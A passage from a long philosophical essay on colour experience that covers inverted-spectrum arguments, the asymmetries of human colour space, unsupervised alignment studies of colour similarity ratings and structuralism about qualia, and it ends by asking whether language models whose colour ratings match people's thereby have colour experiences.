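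But people do not demand such a link everywhere. Intense light looks bright, and hardly anyone worries that other people might see a lamp grow dimmer as its light gets stronger. Scientists have not derived the look of brightness from physics either. The connection just seems natural, and Unwin thinks that hues seem more mysterious because people do not notice any structure in them. He wants to uncover that structure by finding connections with other senses. Yellow and green, for example, look "sharp" or "citrusy" to him and to many people he has asked, while red, blue and purple do not. He gives each hue three settings:

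| Hue | Pure (1) or mixed (2) | Warm (1) or cool (−1) | Sharp (1) or not (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Orange | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow-green | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Turquoise | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Purple | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The model for this is a musical synthesiser. Musicians who know what its controls do can often predict how a new combination of settings will sound. Unwin's three settings allow 18 combinations, and the familiar hues use eight of them. He suggests that a better version of the table might describe hues that nobody has seen, perhaps including cool red. If neuroscientists also found suitable links between the brain's responses to red and to warmth, they would have begun to explain why red looks warm. Unwin admits there is little evidence for such links so far.

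The numbers in the table do not by themselves determine which hue is red, because exchanging the numbers in the last two columns swaps red and green but leaves yellow and blue where they are. We can tell which hue is red only because the words "warm" and "sharp" in the column headings refer to sensations that people already know. Explaining red this way would connect its look with the feeling of warmth, but that feeling raises the same question as the look of red. The table also cannot yet describe a cool red, because changing red's warmth from 1 to −1 gives the settings for blue.

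Unwin points out that a dualist could accept explanations like these as easily as a physicalist. The law of gravity might have been different, but it still explains the orbits of the planets, and a law connecting brain states with experiences could likewise explain how colours look. He also considers the objection that if explaining something means making it less puzzling, the easiest way to explain it is to stop being curious. He answers that every good explanation leaves something out. That is true, but his explanations leave out the part that Levine asked about.

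### Which steps survive if Hering was wrong?

Step 3, the match between colours and physiology, fails as Hardin stated it. The retina's two opponent channels do not line up with the pure hues, and the hue cancellation experiments do not show which processes the brain uses. Horst's account of pure yellow fails for the same reason, since he took the opponent cells in the retina to be Hering's processes. The proposed link between warmth and excitation has the further problem that red and green light each excite some retinal cells and inhibit others, because the retina contains both L−M and M−L cells.

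Part of step 1, the structure of colour appearance, still holds. We can show without Hering's physiology that orange is more like red than like green, and that people can distinguish more steps in some parts of the hue circle than in others. The claim that some hues are pure is less secure, given the results from the Tsimane' and because people can rate colours just as reliably with a different set of four hues.

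This creates a bigger problem for step 2, the claim that the structure is essential to colour. Hardin's imaginary observer understands a request for pure green and is baffled by one for pure orange, but she may have learned at school which colours count as basic. If the purity of yellow depends partly on what people learn, yellow could lack it and still be yellow.

People's judgements of how similar colours are are enough to show the asymmetry in step 4, so it does not depend on Hering's theory. They do not settle whether the asymmetry rules out every possible swap of colours.

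Step 5, the conclusion, loses its evidence, but nobody has refuted it. When Hardin restated the argument in 1998, he asked for an account of central rather than peripheral processes, so a mismatch in the retina does not show that the conclusion is false. Forder and colleagues found that a brain response came earlier for pure hues than for mixed ones, but this difference in timing does not show that pure hues involve one process and mixed hues two, as Hardin's argument requires.

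Neuroscientists have had more success finding brain activity that matches the similarities between colours. In Brouwer and Heeger's scans, similar colours produced similar patterns of activity in V4 and VO1. This favours Clark's approach over Hardin's, since Clark does not rely on Hering's processes. But almost any orderly code for hue gives similar responses to similar hues, so the match is weak evidence that an experience of red is a particular brain state. Clark's description also covers how colours combine, and neuroscientists have still found no neural match for that part.

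### Could natural scenes supply the missing step?

The sparse-coding model of Belsten and colleagues includes the difference that Hardin wanted. With six directions, it gives yellow its own direction and represents orange as a combination of red and yellow. Unlike Hering's theory, it also provides a reason for using these directions, which is that they represent the colours of natural scenes efficiently.

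The model does not yet restore the match Hardin needed between how colours look and what happens in the brain, because nobody has found neurons that use the model's directions. For now, it gives neuroscientists a reason to look for a particular pattern in the cortex.

Not every study of the environment leads to four pure hues. In *RGB Colors and Ecological Optics*, Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner (2021) start from daylight and the physical limits on how much light a surface can reflect. They find that these naturally divide the spectrum into three parts for an eye with three classes of cone. This division may be useful for describing the colours of objects, but it doesn't obviously explain why yellow should look pure.

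If neuroscientists found cells tuned to the six directions, Hardin's third step would have a better foundation than Hering gave it. Neuroscientists could then explain why yellow looks pure and orange looks mixed, assuming that a colour looks pure when only one direction is active. Levine could still ask why activity along one of those directions looks yellow. The model does not explain this, because its directions are combinations of cone signals, and they have colour names only because people have looked at the corresponding colours and said what they saw.

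## Could two people's colours be swapped without anyone finding out?

Levine's argument requires only that people can imagine the looks of red and green swapped. Other philosophers claim that two people's colour experiences could really be swapped while the people were alike in some important respect, and conclude that functionalism, or even physicalism, is false. John Locke described such a case in 1689, in which a violet gives one man the "idea" that a marigold gives another. Both men call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they can sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appears there.

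Locke wanted to show only that neither man's idea would be false. He suspected that people's colour ideas are mostly very alike, but did not give his reasons. About fifteen years earlier, Nicolas Malebranche doubted that many people have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue.

### What each version of the argument requires

The modern argument usually concerns two people called Invert and Nonvert. Nonvert has normal colour vision. When Invert looks at a tomato, she has the kind of experience that Nonvert has when looking at a lime, although she calls tomatoes red like everyone else. What would follow from such a case depends on how alike the two people are:

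| Conclusion | How Invert and Nonvert must be alike | Status of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism (the mind is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave) is false | In everything they do or would do | Possible |
| Functionalism is false | In the causes, effects and relations of their mental states | Possible |
| Physicalism is false | In every physical respect | Possible |
| There is an explanatory gap | The actual physical account of colour vision is true of both | Only imaginable |

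Byrne and Hilbert (2003) point out in *Color realism and color science* that people who are physically alike are functionally alike, and people who are functionally alike behave alike. But people who behave alike may differ functionally, and people who are functionally alike may differ physically. If Invert and Nonvert behave alike but have different brains, their case refutes behaviourism but may be consistent with functionalism and physicalism.

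Ned Block and Jerry Fodor used the inverted spectrum to argue against functionalism in 1972. They thought that the idea made sense, and that the usual reasons for calling it meaningless were weak. But an idea can make sense and still describe something impossible. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone that gold has atomic number 79, yet nothing with a different atomic number could be gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if making sense were enough, it would be simpler to describe a functional duplicate of Nonvert who has no experiences at all. Inversion is a better example only if it is closer to real life, so the facts about human colour vision matter to the argument.

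### Inversion within one life

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who reports one day that everything red looks blue and everything blue looks red. This person remarks on how cold the glowing coal looks and how warm the sky. Most people would understand him, because he notices the change and can describe it. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1982 that anyone who accepts this case should accept Locke's too, because if one person's colours can differ from other people's for a while, they could differ for a lifetime.

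Block fills in the steps between the two cases with a story about surgery, which Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, divides into four stages:

1. A woman has normal colour vision.
2. The day after an operation that exchanges red and green, ripe strawberries look green to her.
3. Decades later she calls strawberries red without effort and believes that they are red, but she remembers that they used to look different.
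4. After ten more years she loses all memory of the operation and of how things looked before it. She now thinks and talks about colour as everyone else does.

If strawberries still look green to her at stage 4, she functions as she did at stage 1 but has a different experience. The argument is weakest in assuming that they still look green. At stage 3 her memory is evidence that they do, although she could be misremembering, as Dennett argues using surgical cases of his own. By stage 4 nothing she says or does supports the assumption, and a functionalist can say that her colours went back to normal as she adapted.

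Another objection, associated with Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick, is that we can compare the qualities of one person's experiences at different times but not those of two people. On that view, Wittgenstein's case makes sense but Locke's does not. Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, agrees that the cases differ, but only in what anyone could find out. He imagines a drug that exchanges the pigments in a person's L and M cones. People who took it would notice that blood now looked green, but someone born with the pigments exchanged would have no earlier experience to compare.

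Ross adapts the surgical story to argue against physicalism. Suppose the surgeon finds at stage 3 that the woman's brain has undone the operation by itself, but strawberries still look green to her. Her experience would then differ from the one she had at stage 1, although her brain state was the same. This is much harder to accept than Block's version. If her brain were the same in every respect, she would say that nothing was wrong. Something in her brain that was not there before the operation makes her say that strawberries look green, so her brain has not fully returned to its earlier state. A physicalist could attribute her report to a false belief.

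### Which swaps keep every similarity?

Suppose the hues lie on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 90, green at 180 and blue at 270, and the angle between two hues measures how different they look. An orange's hue is at 45 degrees, and we can treat a lime as pure green. The table gives the hue that Invert experiences when she looks at each fruit.

| Kind of swap | Tomato | Orange | Lime | Tomato to orange | Orange to lime |
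|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 45° | 180° | 45° | 135° |
| Only pure red and pure green change places | 180° | 45° | 0° | 135° | 45° |
| Reflection across the yellow-blue line | 180° | 135° | 0° | 45° | 135° |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 30° | 75° | 210° | 45° | 135° |

If only pure red and pure green change places, Invert will say that an orange looks more like a lime than like a tomato, and people will soon notice. A reflection or a rotation instead applies one rule to every hue. The reflection in the table replaces each hue's angle with 180 degrees minus that angle, and the rotation adds 30 degrees. Both leave the difference between any two hues unchanged, so Invert and Nonvert will agree about how similar any two hues look. There are infinitely many such swaps, because the line of reflection can lie at any angle through the centre and the rotation can be of any size.

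Palmer's analysis, which he first published in 1999, starts from this point. He asks which swaps would survive if researchers tested more than similarity.

Literally reversing the rainbow, a reflection that exchanges red with purple, would be detectable. A person whose rainbow was reversed would experience pure red when looking at purple things, so she would call purple pure and red a mixture, which nobody with normal vision does. To avoid detection by this test, a swap has to send each unique hue (one that looks unmixed) to itself or to another unique hue. That leaves four reflections and four rotations, including the full turn that changes nothing.

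Differences in lightness rule out more of them. Since the most saturated yellows are lighter than the most saturated blues, someone for whom blue and yellow had changed places would say that saturated blues were the lighter ones, unless light and dark had changed places too. If colour space has roughly the shape that Palmer describes, three swaps remain:

- red with green;
- blue with yellow and black with white;
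- all three pairs at once.

Palmer finds the first by far the most plausible. The other two would make snow look black and coal look white.

### Brown, pink and the number of steps

Colour words might rule out these three as well. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the basic colour terms of many languages, which are common single words that apply mainly to colours and not to objects. English has eleven. Any of Palmer's three swaps turns red, green, blue, yellow, black and white into one another and leaves grey unchanged. The other four are mixtures, and the table shows what each would become. An asterisk marks a colour that has no basic term in English.

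| Term | Mixture of | Red-green swap | Blue-yellow and black-white swap | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | red and yellow | yellow-green* | purple | blue-green* |
| Purple | red and blue | blue-green* | orange | yellow-green* |
| Brown | black and yellow | brown | light blue* | light blue* |
| Pink | white and red | light green* | dark red* | dark green* |

Each swap turns at least two of the named mixtures into colours that have no name of their own. Someone whose red and green were swapped might therefore find it strange that English has a word for pink but none for light green, because pale green things would look to her the way pink things look to other people. If colour categories come from how colours look, no swap of human colours is perfectly symmetrical.

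Palmer is not convinced that this would expose anyone. An invert who had used the usual words since childhood might find them natural. Languages also differ in which mixtures they name. Russian has a word for light blue, *goluboi*, that may count as a basic term. If it does, brown would have a counterpart in the second swap, but pink would still lack one.

The unique-hue test is also less secure than it was in 1999, because later experiments cast some doubt on whether the same four hues are special for everyone. If people partly learn which hues to call pure, someone with a reversed rainbow might have learned to call red pure.

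The number of distinguishable hues is better evidence because it does not depend on words. The Munsell hue circle has five equally spaced hues: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Red is two steps from blue by way of purple, while green is only one step from blue. In a red-green swap, the hues between red and blue would have to fit into the shorter stretch between green and blue. Invert would then see some purples as the same colour although Nonvert can tell them apart, and a matching test would reveal the swap.

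### People with exchanged cone pigments

Some people might really see red and green swapped. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in *Pseudonormal vision* (1996) that the existence of such people follows from standard explanations of colour blindness. According to these explanations, some people are red-green colour-blind because their L cones contain the M pigment, and others because their M cones contain the L pigment. Someone who inherited both changes would have the two pigments exchanged. They would still have three working classes of cone and could tell apart the same lights as anyone else, but a tomato would produce the L−M signal that a lime produces in other people. If everything after the cones was normal, the tomato should look green to them.

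Nida-Rümelin cites Thomas Piantanida's estimate that about 14 men in 10,000 have this condition, which vision scientists call pseudonormal vision. The figure may be too high. If the two changes were independent, multiplying Stockman's UK rates for protanopia and deuteranopia (1 and 1.5 per cent) would give about 1.5 men in 10,000.

The exchange would not swap red and green neatly, because the retina's axes do not line up with the pure hues. Reversing the L−M signal while leaving the S-cone signal alone would shift yellow towards green and blue towards reddish purple. Nida-Rümelin assumes instead that L−M encodes red and green, which would leave yellow and blue unchanged. If the look of a colour depends on these signals, lemons as well as tomatoes would look different to this person, and tests of lightness or unique hues might reveal the difference.

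Biological evidence now also counts against the case. Byrne and Hilbert point out that the pathways beyond the cones might switch along with the pigments, and that the retina's wiring seems to develop independently of which of the two pigments a cone contains. According to *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*, the pigment defines a cone as L, M or S. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* reports that no other known molecular marker distinguishes L cones from M cones. An "L cone with the M pigment" may therefore simply be an M cone.

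If the genes do not label the cones, the visual system could learn which are which from the light they receive. The same study describes an algorithm that sorted simulated cones into classes using only their responses to natural images. It made just seven errors across seven simulated retinas, each with four classes of cone. The responses could also show which class is which, because M cones are closer in sensitivity to S cones than L cones are. A visual system that learned this way would treat exchanged pigments as normal, so the person would not be an invert.

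Experiments on single cones also count against the idea that each cone is tied to one colour. In *The spectral identity of foveal cones is preserved in hue perception*, researchers aimed tiny spots of light at individual cones. People most often reported white. When they saw a hue, it was usually red or yellow for an L cone and green or blue for an M cone, but cones of the same class often produced different colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* now calls it unlikely that exchanged pigments actually invert anyone's colour experience.

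Nida-Rümelin argues that a philosophical theory should not rule out a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously, whether or not anyone has the condition. Ross (1999) replies in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* that this hypothesis relies on the philosophical assumption that how a colour looks depends only on what happens inside the body. Some philosophers think it also depends on which property of objects normally causes the inner state. They could accept that pigments might be exchanged and still say that tomatoes look red to the person, whose brain encodes red with a negative L−M signal instead of a positive one.

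Nida-Rümelin had considered this reply. She found it mysterious that the same brain state could look red in one person and green in another when the brain has no information about what caused it. Ross answers that she has assumed the view in dispute, an objection he also made to Palmer in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999). He seems right that the genetics cannot settle the matter. But even without his objection, the case would not threaten physicalism, because people with exchanged pigments differ physically from everyone else.

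### Does the lopsided shape of colour space defeat the argument?

The asymmetries, which Hardin also used to try to close Levine's explanatory gap, make it doubtful that human colours could be rearranged without some difference in behaviour. But philosophers call a swap detectable if it would make any difference, however small, to what a person is disposed to say or do, so a detectable swap might never be noticed. Experiments that align two people's similarity judgements could look for the difference, but until someone finds it or rules it out, an invert could be living undetected. That possibility raises doubts about whether we know what other people see, but it does not refute functionalism, because an invert who would behave even slightly differently is not a functional duplicate.

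Defenders of the inversion argument answer that functionalism is a theory of all minds, so a single creature with a symmetrical colour space would refute it. Shoemaker suggests a creature that sees only black, white and shades of grey, because swapping light and dark, as in a photographic negative, would preserve every similarity between its shades. Block imagines people much like us who find it as natural to name light green as pink. He adds that a functionalist can hardly say that our experiences are functional states but theirs are not.

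That is fair, but such creatures may not be possible. Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible space of qualities must be asymmetrical. The answer also gives up the advantage inversion had over the example of a duplicate without experiences, which was that inversion seemed closer to real life. Anyone willing to rely on an invented species could use that duplicate instead.

Smaller differences between people do exist. When Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people in 1968 which light looked pure green, the answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light at 505 nanometres can look pure green to one person and bluish to another. But these people choose different lights, so their behaviour differs. Block uses such cases against representationalism instead.

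Palmer proposes that behaviour can reveal the relations between a person's colour experiences but not the experiences themselves, a limit he calls the isomorphism constraint. For example, one person's colours might all be paler than another's, but if that person were also more sensitive to small differences, both would distinguish the same colours. Someone's experiences might even be of an entirely different kind from ours, rather than a rearrangement of them, but have the same lopsided pattern of relations. Similarly, every theorem of projective geometry remains true when "point" and "plane" are exchanged.

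The asymmetries in colour space don't rule out the possibility that two people's colour experiences differ even though the relations among them are all the same. Structuralists about qualia would reject this possibility because they hold that two sets of experiences with all the same relations are the same. A functionalist who wants to rule out every undetectable difference has to defend something like that view, and the shape of colour space is not enough to establish it.

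Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, thinks the argument faces a bigger difficulty than the asymmetries. Suppose Invert and Nonvert both say, "The tomato looks red to me." They speak the same language and use "looks red" in the same way, so they seem to mean the same thing by it and to believe the same thing about how the tomato looks. But if it looks different to each of them, at least one must always be wrong about how tomatoes look. Sundström contrasts them with Carl, who sees colours differently after surgery. Carl learns to say that tomatoes are red but still says that they look green, so he makes no such mistake.

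Block can avoid this result by denying that "looks red" describes the quality of the experience. On his view the phrase means only that the experience represents the tomato as red, so Invert and Nonvert can both be right. But then ordinary colour words do not name the qualities that are supposed to be inverted. An argument that began with the familiar difference between how tomatoes and limes look would become a defence of qualities that nobody can name in a shared language. This is close to the ineffability in the thick sense of "qualia".

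## What do measurements show about whether people see the same colours?

Researchers can test for any swap of colours that would change how similar some of them look. One test is to have two people rate how similar the same pairs of colours look, then check whether their ratings agree. This assumes that one person's experience of a red card corresponds to the other person's experience of the same card. Researchers in Japan and Australia have compared sets of ratings without this assumption, using a method called unsupervised alignment.

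### Matching colours without their names

Suppose Ana and Ben each look at four cards, one red, one orange, one green and one blue, and rate how different the two cards in each pair look. A researcher knows which cards Ana's ratings refer to, but Ben's ratings identify the cards only by the letters A to D.

| Rated difference | Ana's pair | Ben's pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | red and orange | C and D |
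| 4 | green and blue | A and B |
| 6 | orange and green | A and D |
| 7 | red and blue | B and C |
| 8 | red and green | A and C |
| 9 | orange and blue | B and D |

C and D must be red and orange in some order, because no other pair has a rating of 2. B and D must be orange and blue, because no other pair has a rating of 9. D belongs to both pairs, so it is orange, which makes C red, B blue and A green. The other three ratings fit as well. A computer can do the same thing by giving each possible matching a score:

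mismatch = sum over all pairs of (Ana's rating − Ben's rating of the matched pair)²

The correct matching scores 0. Exchanging red and green scores 50, and only one of the 24 possible matchings scores 0.

Now suppose Ben sees the red card the way Ana sees the green one, and the green card the way she sees the red one. He still calls the red card "red", but he rates its difference from the orange card as 6 instead of 2. The best matching then pairs Ana's red with Ben's green card, and the researcher discovers the swap when looking up the letters. In a lopsided set of colours, the method can therefore detect any rearrangement of the same experiences, but it would miss the difference if Ben's experiences were unlike any of Ana's and stood in the same relations to one another.

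The method also fails if the colours form a regular shape. If red, yellow, green and blue were at the corners of a square, with neighbours 5 apart and opposite corners 7 apart, eight of the 24 matchings would score 0, because the square fits onto its copy after any quarter turn or reflection. One of the eight swaps red and green and leaves yellow and blue unchanged.

More ratings would not help. Xu and Kanan (2026) prove in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that a relabelling that leaves every distance unchanged also leaves the mismatch unchanged, whatever the sample size. When they simulated nine hues spaced evenly around a circle, increasing the number of starting points for the computer's search from 5 to 320 only reduced the average error from 0.638 to 0.623. The problem did not occur with nine irregularly spaced points.

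People's judgements of nine evenly spaced hues were less regular than the colour circle used to generate the hues. On a scale where 0 means that a relabelling changes none of the distances, a rotation scored 0.003 on the ideal circle but 0.26 in people's judgements. With enough starting points, the computer recovered the correct matching every time. These results are further evidence that human colour space is lopsided. It is not extremely lopsided, though, since the lowest score for a relabelling that moved at least half of the hues a long way was only 0.085.

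### Ninety-three colours and 683 people

The largest study of this kind is *Is my "red" your "red"?* by Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025). They collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind. They checked the second group with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people read numbers made of coloured dots. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had red-green deficiencies.

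The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, too few to reconstruct one person's colour space. Kawakita and colleagues therefore drew two separate groups of 128 people at random and combined the ratings within each group. For each group, they placed the 93 colours as points in a space so that the distances between points fitted the ratings as well as possible. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups.

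There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colours with 93 others, so no computer can try them all. Kawakita and colleagues used Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which starts from a rough matching and improves it step by step. It gives each colour in one group a probability of corresponding to each colour in the other. They ran it 200 times per comparison with different settings and starting points, and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They checked which colours the method had paired only after selecting that result.

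| Groups compared | Correct colour is the likeliest match | Correct colour is among the three likeliest | Correct colour is among the five likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Many of the 93 colours are nearly the same, and swapping two such neighbours hardly changes the mismatch, which helps explain why the rate was only 51 per cent. In Xu and Kanan's analysis of the 93-colour data, every run mismatched some colours, but none of the errors were large.

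The failure to match typical and colour-blind groups is more informative than an ordinary comparison would have been. For one pair of groups, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.66, which many researchers would call fairly similar. Yet the matching was no better than chance, probably because reddish and greenish colours lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for people with typical colour vision. In simulations by Kawakita and colleagues, matching between structures with correlations of about 0.7 ranged from nearly perfect to chance.

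The successful alignment among people with typical vision is harder to interpret, because two large random groups from one population will have similar averages however much the individuals differ. If half of all people had one colour structure and half had another, both groups would average to about the same blend, and the alignment could still succeed. One person in 128 with swapped colours would hardly affect the result. So the study shows mainly that the average structure is asymmetrical enough, and the ratings precise enough, to match colours between groups without using their names.

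Pooling ratings from different people also brings back part of the assumption the method was meant to avoid, because the researchers had to treat a given pair of cards as the same pair for everyone in a group.

### Differences between individuals

Masafumi Oizumi, one of the study's lead researchers, acknowledged in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that because the team had not aligned individuals, "we could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues plan to collect ratings of every pair of colours from individual participants, which they estimate would require more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

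A smaller study did build a colour space for each person. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, asked people to compare 58 colours three at a time and fitted a three-dimensional space to some of each participant's answers. That space predicted the participant's remaining answers better than other people's spaces did (p < 0.0001), and better than CIELAB, a standard colour space (p < 0.0005). The spaces fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and one in which colours changed more continuously.

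People differ reliably in how they judge colours, and averaging over 128 people hides this. It is less clear that colours look different to people in the two clusters, because some participants may have sorted colours by name while others attended to fine differences in shade. The study also kept the colours labelled when it compared people's spaces, so it does not show how well one person's space would fit another's without labels.

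People also differ in which stimulus looks pure red to them and which stimuli they call red. *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming* (Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between the two as uncertain. Aligning individuals' colour spaces might detect such differences. If Ben's whole colour space were shifted slightly relative to Ana's, the alignment might match her red to a card that looks a little orange to her.

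### Children's ratings and adults' ratings

If people learned how similar colours look from the words for them, young children should give different ratings from adults. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* describes how Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. Each participant rated pairs from a set of nine colours on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". A touch panel let the youngest take part with very little language, and about half of the three-year-olds finished the task and answered reliably.

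The pattern of ratings was much the same at all ages and in both countries, though children's ratings for a few pairs of colours moved gradually towards those of adults. Moriguchi was surprised by this consistency, because children's understanding and use of colour names change a great deal over these years. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come mainly from vocabulary, at least for nine clearly different colours.

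The small changes with age may not be real. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, simulated children's ratings by adding errors to adults' ratings. They replaced some ratings with random ones, from 20 per cent for a three-year-old down to 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old, and made the younger children's other ratings more variable. The simulated ratings showed the same changes with age as the real children's ratings.

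This happens because random answers can move an average rating at the end of the scale in only one direction. Suppose an adult would rate a pair 1. Random answers on a four-point scale average 2.5, so a child who answers at random a fifth of the time will average 1.3, and one who answers at random a twentieth of the time will average about 1.08. The ratings then seem to change with age, although the colours look the same to both children. This criticism doesn't undermine the main finding. If anything, it suggests that children and adults are more alike than Moriguchi and colleagues reported.

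Bosten and Franklin also object to calling the results "qualia structures". Models of early visual signals already account well for similarity ratings like these, so the ratings cannot isolate whatever is specific to qualia. Two people with similar eyes might therefore give similar ratings whatever their experiences were like. This objection is strong if qualia are intrinsic and private properties, but weaker if "qualia" has the thin sense that Kawakita and colleagues adopt, since someone who rates how alike two colours look is describing their experience even if cone signals explain the rating. However, Kawakita and colleagues concede that the ratings may also reflect concepts and other knowledge about colours.

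### Predicting colours from other people's brains

Ratings show only the relations between colours. Brain scans can test whether the same colour produces a similar response in different people. If it does, some kinds of swap would be less likely. In 2025 Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels reported a study of 15 people who looked at shades of red, green and yellow. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they recorded activity across the visual areas of the brain and could predict which colour a person was seeing by comparing that person's activity with the other people's responses. The responses must therefore have something in common.

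Bannert and Bartels do not know why brains respond to colours in similar ways. Bosten, who was not involved in their research, said she was surprised by the suggestion that brain cells have biases towards particular colours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others*.

This is useful evidence against a swap that begins in the eye or the early visual system. If someone's signals for red and green were swapped before they reached the cortex, a program trained on other people's brain scans might mistake red for green. But such people are probably too rare to turn up among 15 participants. Scans also average over large numbers of neurons, so two brains could produce similar scans and still differ in detail.

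Inferring similar experiences from similar brain responses requires assuming that similar brain states go with similar experiences. The scans cannot settle whether this assumption is true, and Bartels himself says that they cannot show how it feels to see red.

### Structuralism about qualia

Structuralists about qualia hold that an experience's relations to other experiences fix its quality. If so, matching ratings could be evidence of matching experiences. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes a version in which the redness of red is defined by relations such as being more like the orangeness of orange than like the blueness of blue. If this version is right, and Ana's and Ben's colours have exactly the same lopsided pattern of relations, then red looks the same to both of them.

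Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that if two people's structures don't match, their experiences must differ, but they don't treat a match as sufficient for having the same experiences. On this more cautious view, the results for colour-blind people support a firmer conclusion than the results for people with typical vision.

Someone might accept the stronger view, that there is nothing to the experience of red beyond its relations to other colour experiences, because of a point Oizumi makes. It is very hard to explain the experience of red by referring only to red, but fairly easy to say that it is closer to pink than to green. This is a reason for scientists to study relations. It is a weaker reason to think there is nothing else to red, since anything else might be the part that people cannot describe.

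Symmetrical structures cause another difficulty for structuralists. In the square of four colours, red's distances from the other three corners match green's. A description that mentions only relations therefore fits red and green equally well, although someone who sees both can tell them apart. The asymmetry of human colour space does not fully solve this problem, because structuralism, like functionalism, is meant to cover all possible minds.

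Including more relations can make a structure less symmetrical. Kawakita and colleagues suggest adding comparisons between the senses, such as between a colour and a musical note, reasoning that more relations characterise an experience more uniquely. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who also led the study, has proposed that relations between qualia may not be symmetrical, according to Closer To Truth's *Tsuchiya's relational approach to consciousness*. Then red's relation to orange might differ from orange's relation to red. Such additions could rule out more swaps, but they would not show that experience consists only of relations.

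### Allen's objection

The philosopher Keith Allen thinks the results don't support the popular conclusion that everyone sees the same colours. His paper *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* criticises research by Tsuchiya, Oizumi and their colleagues, which *New Scientist* described as the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of colour. Allen takes the hypothesis behind the research to be that two people's experiences are identical if they have the same overall structure and different if they don't. He objects that a difference anywhere in a structure changes the relations throughout it, so on this hypothesis someone who sees red differently from you must see every other colour differently too.

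In the four-card example, suppose Ben rates red and orange 3 apart, Ana rates them 2 apart, and all their other ratings agree. Both rate green 8 from red, 6 from orange and 4 from blue, but a strict structuralist would still say that their greens differ slightly. On this view, green is identified partly by its distance from red, and red partly by its distance from orange, so a difference in their reds also makes their greens different.

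If this is right, strict structuralism combined with real measurements leads to nearly the opposite of the popular conclusion. Zimnicki and Rogers found reliable differences between individuals' colour spaces. A strict structuralist who took those to be differences in experience would have to say that people hardly ever share even one colour experience. They would also have to say that a red-green colour-blind person sees blue differently from everyone else simply because that person sees red differently. That may be true, but it should not follow from a definition.

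Kawakita and colleagues can easily reply that they never claimed a matching structure guarantees the same experience. But part of the objection still applies, because they do conjecture that mismatched structures correspond to different experiences, and they would need to say which experiences differ.

A structuralist could also say that experiences can be more or less alike, and that a small difference between structures makes only a small difference to each colour. This fits how researchers use the method. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, for example, sets out a test to measure how similar two people's structures are and whether they match in detail or only in broad categories, with part of each person's structure expected to be idiosyncratic. This seems to be the better reply, but it means that "Is my red your red?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer, and structuralists need a principled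 way to decide how much each relation counts. Ben's changed rating should presumably matter more for his red than for his green, but the idea that relations fix quality is not enough on its own to determine how much more.

### Structure without experience

Comparisons with language models test how much a matching structure can show. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), Kawakita and colleagues compared people's ratings of the 93 colours with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and report that the method could align a language model's ratings with those of people with typical vision. Those models are now old, and in 2026 researchers have mostly used networks that process images to study which features of human colour judgement different networks reproduce. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Igali and Shamoi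 tested eleven of these against 86 overlapping colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. Two networks trained to fill in missing parts of images did best, with correlations of about 0.67, while the others reached 0.58 at most. But Igali and Shamoi also describe a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, came closest to people's similarity ratings. Xu and Kanan found that the choice of colours also affects the results. When they tried to match two halves of the same network's responses to nine evenly spaced hues, 75 per cent of the attempts went badly wrong, but only 2 per cent did with nine better-chosen colours.

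Neither Allen nor Kawakita and colleagues conclude that a language model has colour experiences from the fact that its ratings match people's. A model that learned from what people have written about colours could reproduce the pattern of their judgements whether or not it experienced anything. A structuralist who thinks structure alone is enough for experience would have to accept that GPT-4 saw red, or find some further structure that it lacked. It is more plausible that relations fix the quality of a state only if the state is already an experience. In that case, a matching structure could at most show which colour someone experiences, and we would need other evidence that they experience any colour at all.

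## Can science tell you what a colour you have never seen looks like?

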